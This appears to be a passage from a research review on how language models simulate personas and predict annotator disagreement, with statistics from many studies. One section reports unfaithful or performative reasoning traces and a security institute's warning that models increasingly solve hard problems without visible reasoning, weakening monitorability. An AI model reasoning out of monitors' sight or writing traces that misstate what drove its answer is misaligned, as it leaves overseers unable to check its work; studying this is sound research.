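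A model's answers for the same persona can be fairly stable across runs. When Suchecki and Florès generated answers repeatedly for each persona, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that the personas didn't explain.

### Whether the trace causes the answer

A reasoning trace may discuss the persona at length even if the persona changed the label by some other means. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes information that reaches the answer through the written reasoning from information that reaches it directly from the prompt. A model with a persona can use both routes, because it can still draw on the whole prompt when it chooses a label. The direct route can be strong, as Gemma 3 27B's answers to the Political Compass questionnaire showed.

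Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the direct route inside three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their method requires two prompts that differ in one word, such as "good student" and "bad student". They ran the model on the first prompt and saved its activations, the numbers that its layers compute. Then they ran it on the second prompt, replaced one component's activations with the saved ones, and measured how far this moved the answer towards the one for the first prompt.

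Poonia and Jain replaced activations in Llama 3.2 1B for ten pairs of personas, using multiple-choice exam questions that the first persona answered correctly and the second got wrong. The components that mattered most were the early layers that process each token separately and the middle attention layers, which carry information between tokens. In the first of the early layers, replacing the activations at the persona word alone had nearly the same effect as replacing them at every token. They conclude that the early layers build a richer representation of the persona, which the attention layers then use to influence the answer.

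The model answered in a single token, so written reasoning could not have affected the answer. This is good evidence that a persona can influence an answer without written reasoning, at least in very small models. However, the effect on accuracy was tiny: the probability of the correct answer was on average 0.27 percentage points lower for negatively described students than for positively described ones. Factual exam questions also differ from tweets, where a persona ought to change the answer.

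In a common test of models that write a reasoning trace, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model acknowledges using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier work in which reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time. A persona might also influence a label without being acknowledged, so a trace that never mentions the far-right reader doesn't prove that the persona had no effect.

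Longer reasoning may also have no effect on the judgment. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when they settled on an answer. On seven reasoning benchmarks, the models often kept reasoning after that point. A model given a persona could similarly settle on "not offensive" as soon as it reads "far-right" and then write several sentences about the reader's distrust of Democrats. Those sentences would look like careful perspective-taking, but the label would not depend on them.

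However, traces do sometimes affect a model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also links a trace's causal role to task difficulty. V3's poor results without a trace suggest that R1 may have needed one, even though judging a short tweet may seem easy, unless R1's extra training had made it better at answering directly.

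Swapping traces would help to settle this. An experimenter could give R1 the far-right prompt together with the reasoning it had written for the progressive persona, remove any sentence that states the verdict, and ask for a label. If R1 gave the progressive label, the persona would be working mainly through the trace. If it gave the far-right label, the direct route would be stronger. (The inserted trace should not name the progressive reader, or R1 might notice the mismatch and discard it.)

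### Hard problems without visible reasoning

The strongest current models depend less on written reasoning than R1 did. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models in the test could solve only problems that take about six minutes or less.

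*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, using a wider set of tasks. One of these, the Sally–Anne test, is especially relevant to personas. The model must predict where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away, so the answer depends on what she believes rather than where the object is. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this test than earlier models, again without written reasoning.

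Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without a written trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do this better when their base model is better at predicting text, which is what developers train base models to do.

Nobody appears to have tested whether GPT-6 Astra can apply a political persona without written reasoning. But a person needs only a few seconds to work out how Linda Carter would react to a rude tweet, far less time than a 40-minute mathematics problem takes. If the model can do this without writing anything down, its labels might separate the personas just as well at low effort as at high effort. An experimenter who saw no difference between effort levels could then wrongly conclude that reasoning about the persona doesn't matter, when the model had done that reasoning without writing it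 down.

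## Whether the persona's answers match real people

Measuring persona fidelity requires data on people whose traits and answers are both known, which the election tweets don't provide. With such data, researchers can describe each person to the model, ask it questions the person has already answered, and compare the two sets of answers.

### Scoring a match with a person or a group

A model's persona answers can be compared with individuals' answers or with the split of answers across a group, and a model that does better on one comparison can do worse on the other. Suppose 60 of 100 far-right readers call a tweet offensive. A model that answers "offensive" for all 100 matches 60 of them but makes the group look unanimous. If it instead answers "offensive" for a random 60, it reproduces the group's split but matches only about 52 individuals.

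Kinzinger and Hartmann scored their imitations of German survey participants person by person, using three measures. Accuracy is 1 for an exact match and 0 for the largest possible miss, with partial credit in between on ordered scales. Correlation, calculated across participants for each question, shows whether the model gives higher answers for people who gave higher answers themselves. The variance ratio, despite its name, is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a lower ratio means the model makes people too similar.

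Here is an invented example with four people and a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Answers for the four people | Accuracy | Correlation | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 3, 5, 6 | | | |
| Model A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Model A does not use the persona, yet it is as accurate as Model B, which ranks the four people correctly but places them all too high. In the German survey, Qwen 3 reached an accuracy of about 0.65 with no information about the person. Many questions have a common answer that a model can guess. Correlation better shows whether a model has used a persona correctly, because a model cannot rank participants without information about them.

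Even a perfect imitation would not score 1 on every measure, because people change their answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe work by Park and colleagues, who divided a model's accuracy by how accurately participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. On that scale, 1 means the model predicts participants' answers as accurately as the participants reproduce them.

### Thinking and non-thinking models against German survey respondents

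Kinzinger and Hartmann used the 2023 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They set aside 183 questions for testing and built each persona from the participant's other answers. The smallest personas contained 38 background facts, and the largest added the answers to 728 more questions. The model received each persona either as a written summary or as a list of questions and answers. The experiment produced about 2.1 million answers across all the combinations.

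The table shows the average effect of thinking across ten combinations of persona size and format.

| Model | Thinking and non-thinking versions | Change in correlation | Running time with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (30 billion parameters) | Two separately trained checkpoints | +0.073 | 21 times as long |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion) | One checkpoint, different prompts | +0.036 | 5 times as long |
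| Ministral 3 (14 billion) | Two separately trained checkpoints | −0.015 (not significant) | 3 times as long |

Average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in every model. Qwen 3 had the largest gain, but some of it could come from differences in how its two checkpoints were trained. Only Gemma 4 was compared with itself.

This is the most direct evidence that explicit reasoning can make a model's answers fit the people described better, not just vary more between personas. The improvement is modest. In the best case, Qwen 3 with the full list of answers, the correlation rose from 0.504 to 0.590. The squared correlation, a rough measure of how much of the variation between people the model captured, rose from about 25% to 35%.

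In Gemma 4, thinking also raised the variance ratio from 0.83 to 0.93, so the simulated people became almost as varied as the real ones. Random variation could also raise this ratio, but it would lower the correlation, and Gemma's correlation rose. At least part of the added variety therefore matched real differences between people. Accuracy can still stay flat because a model that makes people more distinct also makes bigger mistakes when it gets someone wrong. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that thinking helps a model weigh conflicting clues about a person, which increases the differences between simulated respondents.

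It is less clear that the result applies to judgments such as whether a tweet is offensive. Only about 7 of the 183 test questions concern attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others are about work, housing, income or migration, where reasoning could help a model deduce one fact from another, such as a person's likely income from their job and working hours. The significance tests also compare ten versions of the prompt on the same participants and questions, so they show that the effect is consistent across prompts, but not that it would hold for a different questionnaire.

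### Demographic personas and the groups they describe

Yang and colleagues tested whether models given a persona answer like the matching group of real people. They used two sets of texts labelled by annotators from six American groups, which combined two age ranges (under 36 and over 38) with three ethnicities (African American, Hispanic and Caucasian). One set had 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense, and the other had 263 sentences from film reviews to label as positive, negative or neither. They gave Mistral-Medium, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B twelve personas, such as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male", and again had the models reason in character.

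The twelve personas gave almost the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement, was between 0.88 and 0.95 on the common-sense questions and between 0.84 and 0.98 on the film reviews. Personas also did not bring a model's answers closer to those of the group they described. For GPT-OSS and Mistral, most differences from the answers given without a persona were not statistically significant. Qwen3 matched the groups less well with a persona, and its score on the film reviews fell by 9.2 points for the young black woman. The persona that best matched a group's labels often described a different group.

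Some of this similarity is probably correct, because anyone can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a film. The models scored around 95% on that task without any persona. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these demographic personas didn't help on these tasks than that models can't represent demographic differences. Political personas have much stronger effects, at least on political and offensive texts.

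Asking for reasoning hardly changed how well the personas' answers matched those of real people. When Yang and colleagues removed the instruction to think step by step, the personas' average score changed by no more than half a point in any model on either task. But GPT-OSS and Qwen3 are reasoning models and probably kept reasoning without the instruction, so the result mainly reflects the wording of the prompt.

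Personas helped in one case. On the hate-speech posts, 11 of 21 single-trait personas brought Mistral-Medium's labels significantly closer to the human ones. The atheist persona did best, cutting the average error from 0.72 to 0.55 steps on the three-step scale from normal to offensive to hate speech. With Qwen3, though, 16 of the 21 personas made the labels significantly worse.

Mistral's improvement is weak evidence that it understands atheists. The "correct" label was the majority opinion of three annotators whose demographics the dataset doesn't report. All three models tended to call posts more hateful than the annotators did, and the personas that scored best showed this tendency less. For Mistral, the same three personas (atheist, white and not lonely) scored best whether the posts targeted an ethnicity or a religion. They probably made the model more lenient in general, which happened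 to correct its existing bias.

An older model shows a similar lack of variety on a task where people disagree more. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, tested Llama 2 13B with personas based on the annotators of two datasets. One contained 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, labelled by three Muslims or immigrants in Britain and three researchers with a Western background. Agreement among the six people, measured by alpha, was only 0.35. Among the six individual personas it was at least 0.58, even with the model's output set to be quite random.

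The second dataset consisted of conversations with chatbots that eight experts in gender studies had checked for abuse. Seven of the experts best matched the persona of Olivia, a white British woman, and the eighth best matched another white British woman. The other six personas were not the best match for any expert. In the Brexit data, the persona of a male Muslim migrant matched two annotators, both from the Western group. This mismatch may partly come from the prompt's wording, since a sample prompt asked whether a tweet expressed hate "towards Brexit", which is different from asking whether a tweet about Brexit is hateful.

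### Whether reasoning models reproduce human bias

People sometimes engage in motivated reasoning, in which they process information to reach a conclusion they already want, such as their party's position. A faithful simulation of partisans should reproduce this, so a model that reasons more carefully could be less faithful if it weighs arguments more fairly than people do.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American experiments that originally had 8,558 participants. In one, people read about an energy law, and some learned which parties supported it. Some participants were told they would have to justify their party affiliation, which should encourage loyalty, and this made them agree more with their party. Others were told they would have to give reasons for their opinion, which should encourage accuracy, but this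 had no effect compared with the control group.

The researchers gave the same materials to ten models, one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each of five companies. The main runs used no persona. For each experiment, they compared each model's average answers across the conditions with the human averages, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. No model had a strong positive correlation. The highest value was 0.53, for the non-reasoning GPT-4o mini in the experiment on the energy law. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 0.30 in the same experiment.

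In the study by Pate and colleagues, both models in a pair gave enough answers to compare in only eight cases. The reasoning model followed the human pattern more closely in three of these and less closely in five, so the study provides no evidence that reasoning models match real people better. The reasoning models also failed to answer more often. Pate and colleagues had to exclude them from 11 of the 20 possible comparisons and the other models from 7.

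The researchers then asked the five non-reasoning models to give their reasoning before the answer. The models responded more often, and their opinions usually became more consistent with their own ratings of the arguments. In the experiment on oil drilling and immigration, for example, the correlation between GPT-4o mini's opinions and its argument ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.79, about the same as in people. But the models' opinions did not follow the human pattern any more closely.

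Pate and colleagues added demographic personas in only one of the four experiments, the one on fracking and carbon nanotubes. They drew the personas from the distribution of traits in the original sample, including age, race, income, party, ideology and interest in politics. The personas changed the models' answers, but every correlation with the human results stayed below 0.24 for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

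A match would have been hard to detect in this experiment because it had only 12 conditions, so even a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance. Without personas, the models had also supported both technologies almost unanimously in every condition, which left little variation to compare with people's. Pate and colleagues cite earlier studies in which personas led models to show motivated reasoning, so their result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that a persona can't produce it.

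### Why demographic facts reveal so little

Demographics usually explain only a small part of the variation between annotators. Suppose a group has equal numbers of older and younger readers, and 60% of the older readers and 40% of the younger ones call a tweet offensive. Despite this gap of 20 percentage points, knowing a reader's age only raises the chance of guessing their answer correctly from 50% to 60%.

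Age explains an even smaller share of the variation. If "offensive" is scored as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the variance over all readers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Age therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variation. No prediction based on age alone could have a correlation above 0.2 (the square root of 0.04) with these readers' answers, however well the model reasoned. A low individual score may reflect an uninformative persona rather than a poor model. The same model could still correctly predict that 60% of one group and 40% of the other would answer "offensive".

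In the German survey, the smallest personas contained only 38 background facts. With these, correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 depending on the model and prompt, which corresponds to 6% to 13% of the variation between people. The facts included details of work, education and migration, far more than "a 25-year-old Caucasian male" provides. A better model might get more out of the same facts.

Reasoning helped little when the persona contained little information. Averaged over the three models and two formats, it raised the correlation by 0.01 for the smallest personas and by 0.05 for the largest, though the gain did not grow steadily in between. The larger gain for the largest personas makes sense, since reasoning can combine clues about a person but can't supply missing ones.

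### What richer descriptions add

Adding a participant's own earlier answers to the persona helped much more than thinking did. Going from the smallest personas to the largest raised correlation in the German survey by 0.22 on average and accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Adding questions at random worked as well as adding the questions that divide people most, which Kinzinger and Hartmann had expected to be the most useful.

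Giving the model the original questions and answers instead of a written summary raised accuracy by 6.2 points in Gemma 4 and 7.2 in Ministral 3, though it barely changed correlation. A summary can lose the strength of an answer. One participant said that the statement "I react annoyed when others take my attention away" did not apply to her at all, the lowest of six options, but her summary read "She does not react annoyed".

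Giving a persona more survey answers doesn't always make it more accurate. Kinzinger and Hartmann also report a large American evaluation by Peng and colleagues, in which personas built from detailed survey data had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for personas with only 14 demographic variables and 0.734 for an empty persona. The detailed answers apparently contained little that the models could use for the new questions.

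Another approach is to add reasons for the person's answers. In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) started with a person's demographics and eight of their earlier answers, and had a language model explain why the person might have given each answer. For someone dissatisfied with their job, GPT-4 invented a move from manual labor to social work and a growing dislike of paperwork. The researchers added these explanations to the persona and asked the model to predict the person's answers to other questions.

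The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for 750 respondents to American opinion surveys.

| Persona | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 45.7 | 33.0 |
| Earlier answers | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| Both | 49.6 | 42.2 |
| Both, with chain-of-thought prompting | 49.2 | 31.7 |
| Both, with explanations of the earlier answers | 53.7 | 47.0 |

Chain-of-thought reasoning about the new question didn't help GPT-4 and made Mistral much worse, while explanations of the person's earlier answers helped both models. This may be because the explanations started from something the person had really said, whereas chain-of-thought prompting required the model to work towards an unknown answer. An explanation may also turn a narrow fact, such as dissatisfaction with a job, into a broader value that applies to more questions. Since the explanations are also explicit reasoning, written in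 advance and attached to the persona, these results suggest that the subject of the reasoning can matter more than whether the model reasons.

Invented explanations improved predictions of people's answers almost as much as real ones. In a smaller test, 100 people explained their own answers to nine questions, and GPT-4 predicted their answers to 21 others. It was right 39.4% of the time with demographics and earlier answers alone, 46.7% with the best invented explanations, and 48.5% with the real ones. The difference between the last two was not significant. The real explanations were about 41 tokens long, compared with 124 for the invented ones, so the improvement did not come simply from adding text.

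The method is less reliable for movie ratings. Free-form explanations lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 34.8% to 24.8%, but explanations based on a psychological theory of basic human values raised it to 39.9%. Both models are old, and a current reasoning model might work out such values without help.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, warn that extra detail can make personas more alike. They began with personas defined by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. At each step, they measured the average distance between personas in the model's internal activations as it answered questions in character. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the distance fell from 14.4 to 5.9. It also fell in the other five models, though less in those without instruction training.

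The researchers also looked for flattening in the models' answers, since distances between activations don't measure how much answers differ. They found pairs of human groups that disagreed strongly about political questions, moral dilemmas or the look of websites, and checked whether the matching personas disagreed strongly too. The correlation between human and simulated disagreement was at most 0.30 and often negative. For GPT-4o's judgments of websites, it was −0.37.

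The method probably understates how well the models match real people. The researchers chose pairs with especially large human disagreement, which narrows the range of values and so weakens any correlation. Their groups could also combine up to four traits, so some may have contained few people and seemed extreme partly by chance.

Predictions of whether a marketing email would get many clicks were correct 70.0% of the time with personas that gave only an age and a gender, and 58.6% of the time with detailed profiles of the sender's ideal customers. But the two sets of personas described different people, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. A more controlled test added 1,200 to 1,500 tokens of narrative to existing personas while keeping their traits the same. Their agreement with human moral judgments hardly changed, which suggests that length by itself neither helps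 nor harms.

The simulated people in the German survey became slightly more varied as the personas became more detailed, which seems to contradict the idea that detail flattens differences. The source of the detail may explain this. Kinzinger and Hartmann added a particular person's real answers, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined general descriptions they had written themselves. A description such as "makes decisions carefully" could fit millions of people and may lead a model to give the same sensible answer for all of them.

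Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, also found that thinking helps more with some kinds of persona than others. At each turn of a conversation of up to ten turns, models had to identify what the user wanted but had not said, choosing from eight categories. Thinking raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy by 47 percentage points when the users were based on long free-text descriptions distilled from real chats, but the gains were marginal when the users were based on lists of demographic traits.

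Thinking made almost no difference to another model's ratings of how empathetic, human and well suited to the user the replies were. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the users and supplied the correct answers about what they wanted. Thinking may therefore have helped Gemma predict how another language model portrays a person, which is easier to measure than what a real person would want.

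## Predicting how much people disagree

Some experiments leave out the persona and ask, for example, what percentage of people would call a tweet offensive. To answer well, a model has to consider both readers who would object and readers who wouldn't, and estimate how common each group is, although the prompt describes neither. The task therefore tests whether a model that reasons considers several viewpoints or settles on one.

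*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two tasks on the same texts. Entrants had to predict the distribution of annotators' ratings in the first task and which rating each annotator gave in the second. In one exchange, for example, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale, so the correct answer for the first task was 50% for a rating of 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3.

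### VarCorr and DistAlign

Ni and colleagues score estimates of the split with two measures. Let *p* be the share of annotators who apply a label to a text, and let *q* be the model's estimate of that share. The variance of the annotators' labels is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. The model's estimate implies a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). VarCorr is the Pearson correlation between the two variances across all the texts:

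VarCorr = Corr(*p*(1 − *p*), *q*(1 − *q*)).

A high VarCorr means that the model expects more disagreement on the texts that really divide people. DistAlign is the average gap between the estimated share and the real one over *N* texts:

DistAlign = (|*p₁* − *q₁*| + |*p₂* − *q₂*| + … + |*p_N* − *q_N*|) / *N*.

Despite its name, a lower DistAlign is better. This example with two tweets uses numbers from Ni and colleagues:

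| | Tweet 1 | Tweet 2 | DistAlign | VarCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who say "offensive" | 33% | 40% | | |
| Model A's estimate | 40% | 33% | 0.07 | −1 |
| Model B's estimate | 15% | 40% | 0.09 | 1 |

Model A is closer on average, but it ranks the wrong tweet as more divisive. Model B gets the order right but badly underestimates the objections to the first tweet. With only two texts, the correlation can only be −1 or 1. VarCorr also ignores which side the majority is on. If 20% of people find a tweet offensive and the model predicts 80%, both variances are 0.16, so the estimate counts as perfect under VarCorr.

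### Ordinary and reasoning models on contested texts

Ni and colleagues used five datasets from three sources. One contained posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech. Three came from a collection of posts labelled for emotion, with separate yes-or-no labels for positive, negative and ambiguous feelings. The fifth recorded which of two chatbot responses people found more helpful. The researchers took 1,000 random texts and 200 contested ones from each dataset. In the contested texts, at least two annotators disagreed with the majority, and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

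The prompt contained the guidelines from the original dataset, an instruction to consider cultural and social context, and a request for a percentage. Each of the 50 "settings" below is one combination of model size, dataset and prompt, with or without five worked examples.

On the contested texts, chain-of-thought prompting improved the RLHF models' DistAlign in 70% of settings. RLVR models beat RLHF models on those texts in only 18% of settings.

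The 18% win rate makes the RLVR models look worse than they were. The full results reproduce this figure if each RLVR model is compared with the better of the RLHF model's two scores, one with chain-of-thought prompting and one without. Under that rule, an equally good method would win about a third of the time, not half. The RLVR models won about half the settings against RLHF models that answered directly, so they were no worse than those models overall. Against RLHF models that used chain-of-thought, they won about a fifth of the settings and were clearly worse.

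The averages below, calculated from the published scores, cover all five model sizes, all five datasets and both kinds of prompt.

| | VarCorr, random texts (higher is better) | DistAlign, random texts (lower is better) | DistAlign, contested texts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 0.207 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| RLHF, chain-of-thought | 0.232 | 0.239 | 0.225 |
| RLVR | 0.242 | 0.230 | 0.255 |

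On random texts, the RLVR models had the best averages on both measures by a small margin. Many of those texts caused little disagreement, so a model that predicts consensus is usually close. On the contested texts, predicting consensus is less accurate. The RLVR models seem to have identified the divisive texts about as well as the other models did, but to have underestimated how divisive they were.

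On contested texts, chain-of-thought prompting helped more when the prompt had no worked examples. It lowered the average DistAlign, where lower is better, from 0.260 to 0.211 without examples and from 0.243 to 0.238 with them.

A model can also score well on the contested texts by hedging. The minority share there is always between a third and a half, so a program that always answered "50%" would have a DistAlign of at most 0.167, better than all the averages in the table. A good DistAlign here therefore doesn't prove that a model understands who disagrees and why. The higher VarCorr is better evidence that chain-of-thought prompting did more than make the RLHF models cautious.

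The "real" shares are also imprecise because they come from few people, sometimes only four. If 80% of a population would agree about a post, five annotators drawn from it would still split 3–2 about a quarter of the time. The post could then count as contested, and a model that correctly estimated 80% would lose points.

### Asking for a percentage or for repeated answers

For the estimates based on ten answers, Ni and colleagues asked the model each time which label most annotators would choose, then used the share of "yes" answers. Having the model state a percentage worked far better, with a lower DistAlign on contested texts in 98% of comparisons. This is partly because the repeated question is about the majority's view, so a model can correctly give the same answer all ten times even when annotators disagree.

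Repeated answers can lack variety even when the prompt asks for it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave the right percentages, but the prompt had already stated them. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys. A single request for the distribution of answers gave an estimate that differed from the real distribution by 0.22 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Combining single answers from 100 personas gave a difference of 0.46.

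Jang and colleagues traced this failure through the training of one open model, OLMo-2. The gap between the requested distribution and the model's choices was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after training on example responses, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after RLVR. Most of the increase came before RLVR. These figures apply only to repeated choices, and a model that can't vary its choices may still state an accurate percentage.

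### Forcing the model to think longer

If RLVR models settle on an answer too soon, longer reasoning might restore other viewpoints. Ni and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait", which improves results in mathematics. They made this replacement once or twice per answer in the four smaller RLVR models, for a total of 40 settings.

Extending the reasoning rarely produced a significant gain. On random texts, one extension significantly improved DistAlign in 65% of settings. On contested texts, one extension improved it in 60% of settings and two extensions in 57.5%, but neither result was significant. The model may have used the extra text only to justify its first estimate.

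Comparing one model with and without extended thinking gives a similar result. In *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), 45 models predicted how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, economic games and surveys. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, without extended thinking, and scored 39.5 with it.

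### Why the RLVR models expected agreement

To find out why the models differed, Ni and colleagues read the responses of DeepSeek-R1 (the RLVR model) and DeepSeek-V3 (the RLHF model) to 40 texts, half of them contested and half with little disagreement. In 85% of cases, R1's responses focused on the annotation guideline and treated it as something everyone would apply the same way. V3's responses discussed people from different backgrounds more. Both models had received the same instruction to consider such differences.

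One post claimed that technology companies were meeting in secret to steal the 2018 election because the left was desperate to win. R1 did not classify "the left" as a protected group under the guideline, so its reasoning gave no grounds for anyone to call the post hate speech. V3's reasoning included the possibility that people on the left might find the wording offensive.

Ni and colleagues suggest that RLVR teaches a model to focus on the objective parts of a prompt. This is plausible, but they examined only 40 texts and chose those where the two models' estimates differed most, so the sample doesn't show how often the contrast occurs. The explanation also relies on what the models wrote, which may not have determined their estimates.

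V3's wider estimates weren't always more accurate, either. RLHF models gave higher hate-speech scores to posts with exclamation marks or capital letters. None of the annotators called the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, but one RLHF model estimated that 60% of them would, and its RLVR counterpart estimated 30%.

### A named reader and an unnamed crowd

R1's tendency to expect agreement is consistent with its strong response to political personas. A persona prompt gives R1 a viewpoint, but to estimate a percentage, R1 has to think of the viewpoints itself and decide how much weight each deserves.

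Suppose 20% of far-right readers and 80% of progressive readers would call a tweet offensive. If the two groups are equally large, the overall share is 50%. If 90% of readers are progressive, the share is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. A model that can predict each group's reaction exactly may still get the overall share wrong because it lacks information about who the annotators were or leaves out the smaller group.

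Ni and colleagues' results fit this distinction. When they asked for the most likely label instead of a percentage, RLVR models predicted the majority better than RLHF models in 62.5% of settings. V3 showed the reverse pattern, writing about readers with different backgrounds when asked for a percentage but barely using the persona in Pihulski and Kocoń's study. Mentioning that people differ is evidently easier than predicting what a particular person would say.

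Another approach, used in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), is to have a model predict the answers from several demographic perspectives, such as age, gender and religion, and average the predictions. In one example, no answer had more than 30% support, but the model put most of the probability on a single option when asked directly. Its divergence from the human distribution was 0.169, and averaging the perspectives reduced this to 0.019. That example was selected, but the method also did better across the questions with no clear majority. R1 might be well suited to this method because it responds so strongly to a stated viewpoint.

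### What a long trace decides

Xu and Jurgens call the evidence on reasoning and disagreement mixed, citing Ni and colleagues and *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The second paper used texts that 100 people had each labelled, so the share of people choosing each label is known much more precisely. For most of the questions, people read a short passage and decided whether a statement about it was true, false or undetermined. For the rest, they chose which of two explanations better fitted a story.

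The researchers tested seven open reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the scores each model gave the possible answers before and after reasoning. In 19 of 21 comparisons, the model's distribution moved closer to the human one, even in some cases where the model became worse at picking the most popular answer.

Chen and colleagues compared a reasoning model with itself before it reasoned, whereas Ni and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a different model. Their findings may therefore both be correct, though they seem to contradict each other. A reasoning model might improve with reasoning and still do worse than an ordinary model that reasons.

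The improvement may also be weak evidence about the answers a user would see. Models normally turn their raw scores into probabilities with an exponential formula, which exaggerates differences. Chen and colleagues instead divided each score by the total. Scores of 20, 18 and 16 would become 37%, 33% and 30% by their method but 87%, 12% and 2% by the usual one. Their distributions are therefore much flatter than the ones the models actually use. They repeated one later analysis with an exponential formula, but at a setting that also produces flat distributions.

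In that later, more revealing analysis, the researchers gave each model the reasoning texts the other models had written, and calculated how much of the variation in the results came from the text and how much from the model reading it. On one of the three sets of questions, the text accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy but only 8.7% of the variation in closeness to the human distribution, while the model accounted for 83.3% of the latter. The other two sets gave similar results.

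So a trace largely determines which answer comes first, while the probabilities of the remaining answers depend mostly on the model. The influence on the first choice came late in the trace. Traces cut to 60% of their text explained 8.5% of the variation in accuracy, and those cut to 90% explained 65.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to traces ending with a sentence such as "So, A must be the correct choice". Arguments for the other answers may appear earlier, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Threading the Needle*, but such an ending does not reflect them.

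This helps to explain why R1 could do well with personas, since a persona task needs only one verdict.

### Averaging estimates and training on disagreement

A simple remedy is to run the model several times and average the percentages. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that used Qwen3-32B, which reasoned before each estimate. Averaging ten estimates reduced the error on all four datasets, for example from 1.00 to 0.91 on sarcasm ratings. Different runs may use different interpretations, and the average reflects all of them.

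Selecting one of the ten estimates by the quality of its reasoning didn't work. Ruiz and colleagues had another model grade each step of the reasoning and kept the estimate with the best-graded trace, a method that succeeds in mathematics, but the error on sarcasm was 1.01. Always choosing the estimate closest to the human split would have cut the error to 0.51, so grading the reasoning failed to identify the good estimates among the ten. An instruction to consider diverse perspectives gave a small but significant improvement.

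Ni and colleagues trained two small text classifiers, which write no reasoning, on 1,250 to 2,000 texts labeled with how annotators split. On contested texts from four of the five datasets, these classifiers predicted disagreement better than every language model tested, though some of that advantage may come from learning to answer near 50%.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, changed what reinforcement learning rewards. Their models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters each, gave a label, a short rationale and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Part of the reward was

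1 − |*p* − *q*|,

where *p* and *q* are again the real and the estimated share. The rest depended on how well the rationale justified the label and identified reasons for disagreement, as graded by another model.

Suppose 60% of annotators call a tweet offensive. An answer of "offensive" with 90% confidence gets 0.7 from this part of the reward, and "offensive" with 60% confidence gets 1. "Not offensive" with 60% confidence implies that 40% of annotators find the tweet offensive, so it gets 0.8, more than the overconfident answer with the right label. A reward based only on the majority label would give the first two answers the full reward and penalize the third.

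Lu and colleagues tested the method on the collection from which Pihulski and Kocoń took their election tweets. The table shows Qwen3's results, with the average gap calculated the same way as DistAlign.

| Training | Accuracy on the majority label | Average gap | Correlation with human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.269 | 0.58 |
| Examples with majority labels | 81.7% | 0.196 | 0.63 |
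| The same, then a reward for the majority label | 83.1% | 0.202 | 0.61 |
| Examples with human splits and rationales | 80.4% | 0.173 | 0.67 |
| The full method | 83.6% | 0.160 | 0.75 |

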